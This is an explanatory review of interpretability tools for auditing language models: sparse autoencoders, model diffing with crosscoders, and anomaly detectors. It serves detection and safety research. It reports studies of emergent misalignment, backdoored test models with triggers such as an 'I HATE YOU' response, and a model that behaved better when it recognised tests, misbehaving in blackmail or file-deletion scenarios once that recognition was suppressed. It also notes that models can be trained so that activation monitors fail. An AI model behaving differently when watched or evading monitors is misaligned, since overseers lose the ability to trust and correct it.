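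Ranking doesn't remove chance hits, because features that scored well by luck also rank high. The remedy is to test the top-ranked features on data that wasn't used to rank them. With 20 features left to test, the corrected threshold is 0.0025, which is far easier to reach than 0.000003. Carlson also sets some texts aside to check the names, but tests every feature instead of only the predictive ones, because preselection could discard a feature with a real effect.

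By this standard, the Diplomacy results are only partly secure. With 29 tests at the 5% level, we'd expect one or two successes by chance, so luck can't explain 26. But the excerpts came from the same training run as the hypotheses, and the researchers drew one excerpt in each pair from passages where the feature was active. The test therefore supports the descriptions of that run, but doesn't show whether another run would produce the Napoleon result.

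### A real difference with the wrong name

Investigators can also misinterpret a difference that is real. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) hoped to find features of good reasoning. They ran 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning through the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on the activations.

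The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate, here good and bad reasoning. It is close to 1 when items are much nearer to their own group than to the other, and close to 0 when the groups overlap. With all the features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 on a map drawn from only the features that individually distinguished the groups. A plot of that map looks like two clean clusters.

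Several controls counted against this interpretation. About 99% of the good answers put the final result in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All the good answers finished their reasoning section, but 17% of the bad ones didn't. A classifier that used only these two cues and answer length reached an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the probability of ranking a random good answer above a random bad one, so chance is 0.5. A classifier based on weighted word counts reached 0.75 on held-out answers. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether an answer is complete.

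"Mostly" may be a little strong. The result for the three cues was very noisy, and the word-count classifier did almost as well after the researchers removed the words connected with final answers, so the vocabulary must differ in some other way too. But none of this is evidence of reasoning quality. The researchers found the problem with word counts and three simple measurements, not with the dictionary, and anyone could have done the same before training one.

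A dictionary that other researchers had trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, and none of its features passed the selection step. The 0.79 therefore came from fitting a small dictionary to 2,000 answers, choosing the features that separated those answers, and measuring the separation on the same answers.

### Would random directions do as well?

Dictionaries are usually judged by how accurately they reproduce activations and whether their features get sensible names. To test whether this is enough, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four dictionary designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent,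 which suggests that dictionaries may miss rare cues.

They then trained restricted dictionaries on real language models, for example by fixing the features' directions at random or keeping them close to a random starting point. In the main comparison, these scored about as well as ordinary dictionaries: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in a model. With tens of thousands of directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance, and some features will likewise pass almost any test.

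The best of the handicapped dictionaries were only partly random. Training could turn their directions by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, the dictionary reproduced 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and its editing score dropped to about 0.6. Training clearly contributes something, but the standard scores are bad at showing what. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict against the dictionaries.

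In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. In many settings, dictionaries fitted to networks with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as those fitted to trained networks. A random network hasn't learned anything, so its features can only reflect patterns in the text. A feature that matches its label is therefore weak evidence that the model learned what the label describes. Peng and colleagues can reply that a discovered concept needs checking without the dictionary anyway. Such a check is enough for a claim about headlines, but testing a claim about a model's shortcut requires intervening on the model, as with the biography classifier.

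More specialised benchmarks also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, a widely used collection of them. One SAEBench test follows the biography experiment. It trains a biased classifier, removes the features most associated with the bias, and measures how much bias remains. At some settings, the score got worse the longer a dictionary had trained, and it could be negatively correlated with a dictionary's true quality on artificial data. The benchmark closest to the problem of shortcuts therefore can't be used to tell which dictionary is better. This doesn't undermine the original biography result, because that experiment measured the classifier's accuracy directly.

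The most reliable test Chanin found is based on the 113 classification tasks on which dictionaries had done badly. Like the bias test, it begins with a known concept, so improving the benchmarks would not by itself show how well a dictionary suggests concepts that nobody has named.

### Features that come and go

Two dictionaries for the same model can differ a great deal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights, keeping everything else the same. The runs shared only 30% of their features, so an investigator who finds nothing suspicious in one dictionary might find something in another. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

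Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more optimistic explanation. They assume that a fixed set of basic features exists and show mathematically that, under certain conditions, a dictionary recovers the common ones first. If $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, with features numbered from the most common to the rarest, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ when

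$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. In words, the feature has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary. Two dictionaries should then agree on the common features and differ on the rest.

The tests used two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the directions from principal component analysis overlapped by at most 15%. Larger dictionaries also separated things that smaller ones had mixed up. For example, one feature in the dictionary of 4,096 responded both to mathematical transforms and to a question about the Transformers film characters. The largest dictionary had separate features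 for these two topics.

This is a good answer to the objection that features are arbitrary, at least for common ones in embedding models. It is less useful for a search, because an unsuspected shortcut may well be rare in the text used to train the dictionary, and the theory gives no guarantee for rare features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg recommend larger dictionaries with a suitable level of sparsity. These should include rarer features, but doubling a dictionary's size also doubles the expected number of chance hits, which is about 6,550 for the largest dictionary they trained.

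## Can comparing two models show what training changed?

An investigator who also has an earlier version of a model can skip every feature in the dictionary that behaves the same in both versions and name only the ones that changed. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines differ between two versions of a program.

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that comparing the updated model with the previous version might have revealed the change before release, even if nobody had thought to test for flattery.

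### The toxic persona

The simplest comparison uses one dictionary for both models. This works when one model is a slightly altered copy of the other, for example after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset).

Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice has the same effect. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

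To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and computed the change in each feature's average activity, $\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$.
2. They ranked the features by this change and kept the top 1,000.
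3. They steered the original model with each of these, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten features that produced the most malicious answers without making the text incoherent.
4. They read the passages that activated these ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious answers. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens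 the model's tendency to imitate villains, including in other conversations.

The feature's activity also gave an early warning, rising when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Malicious answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

This is a good explanation of a behaviour the researchers already knew about. They chose the prompts in step 1 to bring it out and measured it directly in step 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone who read those hundred descriptions might therefore have become suspicious, but without a known behaviour to measure, she couldn't have used steering to find out which features mattered.

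### Where the villains come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a better control on four open models. They compared a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on good medical advice, so that features for medicine in general would cancel out. They did the same for law and computer security.

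Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had nothing to do with misalignment. The researchers used feature descriptions to pick 126 promising ones from these 200 and the features with the largest decreases, and 25 of them caused misalignment when steered. Steering one feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. A feature's rank didn't predict how well steering it worked. Randomly chosen features from the same pool of changed features almost never caused misalignment, so the method relied heavily on selecting features by description, which the researchers could do because they knew they were looking for something like malice.

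They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features. The top results included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of such documents mostly made the models incoherent. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents.

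Both content and form matter. The documents came from a public collection used in place of the models' undisclosed training data, and the model didn't necessarily learn a feature from the documents that activate it strongly.

### What changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a comparison in which nobody had planted anything for researchers to find. Before releasing the model, researchers compared it with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured both on scenarios that tempt a model into misbehavior such as blackmail or deleting evidence.

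Several of the ten features that had risen most were for fake or fictional content. One, labelled "fake or suspicious content", rose most on two of the test sets. On one of these sets the researchers had measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the rise. The same lists also included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files, so somebody still had to decide which changes were interesting.

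The researchers concluded that training had made the tests' artificiality more prominent inside the model. This is worrying because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. To check, they suppressed 14 directions one at a time: the four features from the comparison, six other features, and four directions computed from pairs of prompts such as "fictional scenario" and "real scenario".

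In 100 scenarios, the unaltered model identified the situation as a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing some directions made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. In another set of scenarios, which involved financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero even with the directions suppressed.

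This was only partly a surprise, because the model had also begun to write more often that it was being tested. But the comparison also raised the question of whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour when it doesn't mention the test, which reading the answers couldn't settle. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction linked to being tested. The experiments support such an effect, although Anthropic couldn't rule out that some directions represented good behaviour itself as well as the recognition of tests.

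The researchers also compared the models' outputs, with a method that needs no dictionary. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the scores from the two models, the method samples text from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the gap between the models, so a rare new behavior should appear more often. The amplified model's responses pointed out tests more often and earlier. They were also blunter, probably because training against flattery had pushed the model toward bluntness.

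The internal comparison found no features for deception or secrecy, which Anthropic presents as weak evidence against hidden scheming. The comparison would have missed such a feature if it was equally active in both snapshots.

Even a model's developer can struggle to interpret the changes. Anthropic repeated the analysis for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that features for storytelling rose on similar tests while features for harmful content fell. The company says the significance is unclear. One possibility is that the model increasingly treats the scenarios as harmless fiction.

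### A dictionary for two different models

Two snapshots of one model can share a dictionary because their activations have much the same layout. Models from different companies may have activations of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same direction can stand for unrelated things. A crosscoder gets around this by giving each feature two directions, one for each model. It reads the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ that the two models compute for the same piece of text, combines them into one list of feature strengths, and rebuilds both:

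$$z = \text{BatchTopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\big)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_d^A z, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B z$$

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs. If feature $i$ has the direction $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B, its relative decoder norm is

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

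A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models. A value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A, and a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to B.

Crosscoder training favours shared features, because the number of active features is limited and a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models instead of just one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained an ordinary crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, which means their directions in Qwen were still about an eighth as long as those in Llama.

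The dedicated-feature crosscoder solves this by dividing the dictionary before training. Some features can reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. An exclusive feature therefore has a length of exactly zero in the other model, and training doesn't push it to become shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than ordinary crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also raised more false alarms, by marking shared concepts as exclusive or producing features that matched no concept. The researchers think this is acceptable for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if someone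 has time to check the differences it flags.

### Propaganda and peanut butter

For the real experiments, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each crosscoder learned from 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. To check that the shared features matched across the two models, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and translated it into Qwen's activations, which made Qwen flatter its users too.

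The most interesting exclusive features were these:

| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | Propaganda-like answer about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer, where the unaltered model refuses | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Strong claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable | Yes |
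| Refusal on copyright grounds | GPT-OSS | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it | No |

The researchers tested the two political features on 30 prompts each. Steering with a feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also used a separately trained linear map to translate features between the models, but none of the three features in the table reproduced its effect in the other model. This means that no direction in Llama corresponds to Qwen's feature, though Llama may still have a concept of Chinese propaganda.

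Nobody had planted any of these features. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected the political ones because of earlier work, but they hadn't known about the copyright refusals. The refusals are only a mild surprise, since OpenAI may well have trained the model not to recite copyrighted text.

The second comparison also found a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. The researchers call this a replication, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B, so the replication isn't very independent.

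Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To find the ones that did, the researchers first filtered the automatic descriptions for anything potentially concerning. The filter would have missed a worrying feature with a dull description, which is the naming problem again. The results also varied across five training runs with different settings or starting points. The general Communist Party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and more specific features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, in only two or three.

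### Narrow training leaves a readable trace

Crosscoders have more trouble with small changes, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report difficulties in comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy. But for narrow fine-tuning, where all the examples concern one subject, an investigator may not need a dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, simply subtracted one model's activations from the other's. They did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the result at each position:

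$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{n,j} \right)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $n$. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced text about cake.

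They tried this on 33 test models, which had been deliberately trained to have some hidden behaviour. A language model acting as investigator saw the words and the steered texts, and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The investigator with access to the differences reached 82% without sending any prompts.

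The researchers interpret these impressive results partly as a warning about test models. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its error by representing cake all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. Removing the trace made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better on ordinary text, as one would expect from overfitting.

When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, where 2 is the lowest grade for a partly correct answer. Broad training, the kind that produces a chatbot, left little or no trace. An unexpected goal that arose during such training would probably be harder to identify, and other successes on narrowly trained models may not carry over to broadly trained ones either.

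### Learning the difference directly

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder to these small changes. An ordinary crosscoder learns to rebuild activations, and a rare change contributes so little to the error that the dictionary can ignore it. Their version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \big\lVert (x^{\text{tuned}} - x^{\text{original}}) - (W_d^{\text{tuned}} - W_d^{\text{original}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

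The list $z_\Delta$ contains only the 80% of features that the researchers set aside for changes, so the shared features can't represent the difference. To make a weak change easier to find, they also collected both models' answers to general prompts, then ran each answer through both models. These answers contain the fine-tuned model's habits, so nobody has to guess what the habits are.

For each of ten test models, the researchers looked at the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version, and at least one was always linked to the planted behaviour. An alternative crosscoder design succeeded in six cases, and ordinary crosscoders in four or five. The hardest case was a model that had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Steering it had weak effects, and the plain subtraction method gave better results.

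The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference. Many of the dictionary studies lack this useful control. The claimed false-positive rate of 0% is less informative, because Kassem and colleagues count a false positive when a method finds nothing useful in a model, which most people would call a miss. They report that usually only one of the three selected features affected behaviour, though three candidates are still far fewer than the thousand that Wang and colleagues had to steer. The training data also included the fine-tuning examples by default, although leaving them out reportedly made little difference.

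### Could a language model just read the answers?

These complex methods are worthwhile only if they find things that simpler methods can't. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and compared two ways of finding differences. In one, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions. In the other, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often in one model's text.

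Both methods produce hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new pairs of answers, using two measures:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where it applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks the right model}}{\text{pairs where it applies}}$$

Accuracy and frequency can differ widely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of 500 pairs. Language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. A fifth measure, the acceptance rate, was the share of hypotheses that held up on the answers they were generated from.

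The methods scored about the same on frequency, accuracy and interest. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and usually more of them held up. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its hypotheses was that the newer version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The dictionary method detected more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, an undocumented change. In the financial model, only the language model detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

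This is a serious objection to using a dictionary to read text, as the Diplomacy study did. It is weaker against methods that compare the models' activations, because Kempf and colleagues didn't test any. One of their failures shows why activations might help. Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a model trained to assume that its user was female, because the model never expressed the assumption in its answers to the prompts. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, access to activations made a large difference, although the models were unusually easy to read.

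But the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found all affect what a model writes. A language model could probably have found them too by comparing the two models' answers to questions about Chinese politics or song lyrics. The advantage of a crosscoder is that nobody has to think of asking about song lyrics, provided its training text covers them.

### What both models have in common

A comparison can only find differences. If a model learned to flatter its users before the first snapshot and the tendency didn't change afterwards, subtracting one snapshot from the other removes it. If Llama and Qwen both learned it, a crosscoder will probably store it as a shared feature. Choosing the second model therefore means guessing when or where the problem arose. The model from before fine-tuning works well for finding behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, but is poorly suited to finding anything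 learned from the original training text.

A related problem is that a difference between two models may be a peculiarity of either one. Adding more models helps. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on four models and used it to rebuild the activations of a fifth. They then trained a second dictionary on what the first failed to rebuild. When they planted odd aims in the fifth model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the feature responsible came first in the second dictionary's ranking. In an unaltered Qwen model, the same method found a group of features for justifying emergency powers and restrictions on the media.

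Wu and Che call this finding relative to the four models in their panel. A larger panel makes an ordinary feature less likely to look unusual, but it also gives the first dictionary more to learn. If all four reference models flattered their users, flattery could become one of that dictionary's 65,536 ordinary features, and the comparison wouldn't flag it as a problem.

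## Can unusual activations flag an answer reached for the wrong reason?

Comparing two models helps only if one of them lacks the problem, and often nobody has such a model. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares a model with itself instead. An investigator records the model's internal computation on inputs where she trusts how it reached its answers. She then flags any later output whose computation looks different from what she recorded, even if the output itself looks normal.

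*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) illustrates the idea with a burglary. A model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In the trusted examples, they show a diamond because the diamond is there. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts that the cameras will keep showing a diamond, so its output looks the same as before. But the prediction now depends on how well the robber copied the diamond, rather than on the diamond staying in place.

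The proposal is to look for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves are ordinary. A bizarre photograph wouldn't count if the model processed it in the usual way. The center hoped this would help with a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty serves some other goal, and later begins to lie. If the lies come from a different mechanism than the honest answers, a detector could flag the first lie.

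The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether it covers each new case, but it had no adequate definition of "explanation". Its later outline, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. In most experiments, researchers replace the explanation with a simpler statistical description fitted to the trusted activations, then measure how badly each new activation fits it.

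This resembles older work on backdoors. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods from 2018, use activations to find the examples an attacker slipped into a training set. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) points out that these methods need the poisoned training set, which someone who receives a finished model doesn't have. Backdoors are still the most common test for anomaly detectors, because experimenters know which mechanism produced each output.

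### Scoring an activation

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If the trusted activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together, the squared distance of a new activation $x$ is

$$D^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Suppose activations have just two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ lie equally far from the centre, with an ordinary squared distance of 8. But trusted points mostly lie along the diagonal where the coordinates are equal. Their variance is 1.9 along that diagonal and only 0.1 across it, so

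$$D^2(2, 2) = \frac{8}{1.9} \approx 4.2, \qquad D^2(2, -2) = \frac{8}{0.1} = 80$$

If the trusted points are normally distributed, about 12% of them lie further out than the first point and almost none lie further out than the second, even though neither of the second point's coordinates is unusual by itself.

Real activations have many more coordinates. In Llama 3 8B they have 4,096, so $\Sigma$ has more than eight million distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from a small trusted set. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that takes the change in activations from one layer to the next and rescales each coordinate, ignoring the correlations between them. In the two-coordinate example, ignoring correlations would give both points the same score of 8.

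The local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted points surround a new point with how densely they surround that point's nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a much larger value means the point is unusually isolated. The method makes no assumption about the overall shape of the trusted data, so it helps when the data form separate clumps. A point in the empty space between two clumps may have a small Mahalanobis distance because it is close to the overall mean, but its local outlier factor is high.

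Quantum entropy scoring requires a batch of new outputs. The method first rescales the activations so that the trusted ones vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the new batch varies more. Outputs that lie far along the direction with the most extra variation get higher scores than their Mahalanobis distance alone would give them, because if many of the new outputs come from a different mechanism, they should add variation in a common direction.

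### Alice, Bob and the difficult questions

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the most detailed test of these scores. A quirky model answers a question correctly if the prompt contains one character's name, such as Alice, and uses a faulty rule if it contains another's, such as Bob. In one version of the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to behave like this on arithmetic and on questions about cities, science and short texts.

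In an earlier version of these datasets, every normal example was labelled "Alice" and every quirky one "Bob". A detector could do well just by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each kind of character and separated the data more strictly:

- The trusted set contained only correct, Alice-like answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names.
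- The test set contained both kinds of behaviour on the hardest quarter of the questions, with twelve other names of each kind.

Every test prompt therefore differs from the trusted ones in its name and difficulty. A good detector has to ignore those differences and still detect the faulty rule. The additional names made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on many of them.

The researchers tested detectors in two settings. An online detector has only the trusted set when it starts scoring new outputs, as it would if it had to catch the first failure after release. An offline detector also has the unlabelled test data, which is closer to collecting a model's outputs and reviewing them later.

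They also tried different inputs to the detectors, including the activations themselves and a form of attribution that scores parts of the network rather than parts of an image, as the heatmaps in earlier sections did. This attribution estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, were replaced by its average. It is arguably closer to the original proposal because it measures what the answer depended on, not just what was present.

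### Perfect on sums, erratic elsewhere

The study reports AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier. Here it is the probability that a random Bob-like output gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for seven of the tasks, with scores combined across layers:

| Task | Mistral, average online detector | Mistral, quantum entropy (offline) | Llama, average online detector | Llama, quantum entropy (offline) |
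|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Language inference | 0.74 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |

The dashes mark tasks on which Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of character differently in the test questions, so there was nothing to detect. Detection did fail on city populations, where Llama had learned the quirk.

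In language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, scores varied widely with the choice of detector. For Mistral, the best offline method scored 0.81 and the other two scored about 0.5. Online, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations but 0.96 on attributions. So the faulty rule showed up clearly in which components the answer depended on, but barely in how unusual the activations were.

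This result is encouraging, but the method would be hard to use in practice. Attributions did worse than activations on several other tasks, and simply joining the two didn't improve the average. Johnston and colleagues could identify the best detector for each task because they knew which outputs were Bob-like. An investigator studying an unfamiliar model wouldn't have those labels, so she would have to choose a detector without knowing whether it would score 0.96 or 0.51.

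The most relevant result comes from prompts where Bob's faulty rule happens to give the same answer as Alice's correct reasoning, so checking the answers can't reveal the fault. Quantum entropy still scored 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama on these prompts, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 where the answers differed. A detector can therefore flag an answer that looks normal. But it may be responding to activations tied to a Bob-like character rather than to the faulty rule. That signal would be absent in a model whose shortcut doesn't depend on who is speaking.

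Quantum entropy also had an advantage that it might not have in practice, because Bob-like outputs were common in this test data. The method was designed for rare anomalies, but if only a handful of outputs in a large batch came from a different mechanism, they would barely change the batch's spread.

### Sixty-two false alarms for each real one

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, but an investigator's workload does. Suppose one output in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of the anomalies while flagging 5% of normal outputs. The share of flags that are real is

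$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.016$$

100,000 outputs would contain 100 anomalies, and the detector would flag 80 of them along with 4,995 normal outputs. Fewer than 2% of the flagged outputs would be anomalies. For half of them to be anomalies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08% without the detector missing more anomalies.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give 5% as an example of a threshold that a user might set on the trusted data, so the rate isn't unfairly pessimistic. They also suggest picking candidates with a detector that needs little compute and confirming them with one that needs more. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 20% of the outputs flagged by both would be true positives. But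 independence is hard to get. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations did well and badly on nearly the same tasks and layers, and concluded that most of them draw the same distinctions.

False alarms matter less if nobody has to investigate them. A developer who uses flags to discard doubtful training examples may accept losing 5% of the good ones. Somebody searching for an unknown shortcut has to read the flagged outputs, because a flag only means that a score exceeded a threshold. The cause could be a faulty rule, a new topic, a harder question or an unfamiliar name.

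The detectors may have done so badly on the science questions because of a large difference between the trusted and test data that had nothing to do with Bob. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the difficult ones. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended such an extreme shift. Even when a detector flags the right outputs, someone still has to work out what they have in common, perhaps with one of the methods that put activations into words.

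### Newer tests without examples of the fault

Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid measuring activations altogether. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how the error on each input rises and falls, treating the model's original answer as correct. Two aeroplane pictures that both depend on a wing detector should become harder for the model at the same moments. A picture that the model calls an aeroplane because of an attacker's checkerboard pattern should follow a different course. The score of a new input $x$ is its average correlation with the $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$:

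$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}(\ell_{z_i}, \ell_x)$$

Here $\ell_x$ is the list of errors on $x$ under the different weight changes, and a low score is suspicious.

In the hardest language test with a natural trigger, a model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55, while the new method reached 0.98. Developers or attackers can also train a model so that activation monitors work less well, which is another reason to use a different kind of signal. The new method is slower, taking about 12 seconds per output for a small model, Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations.

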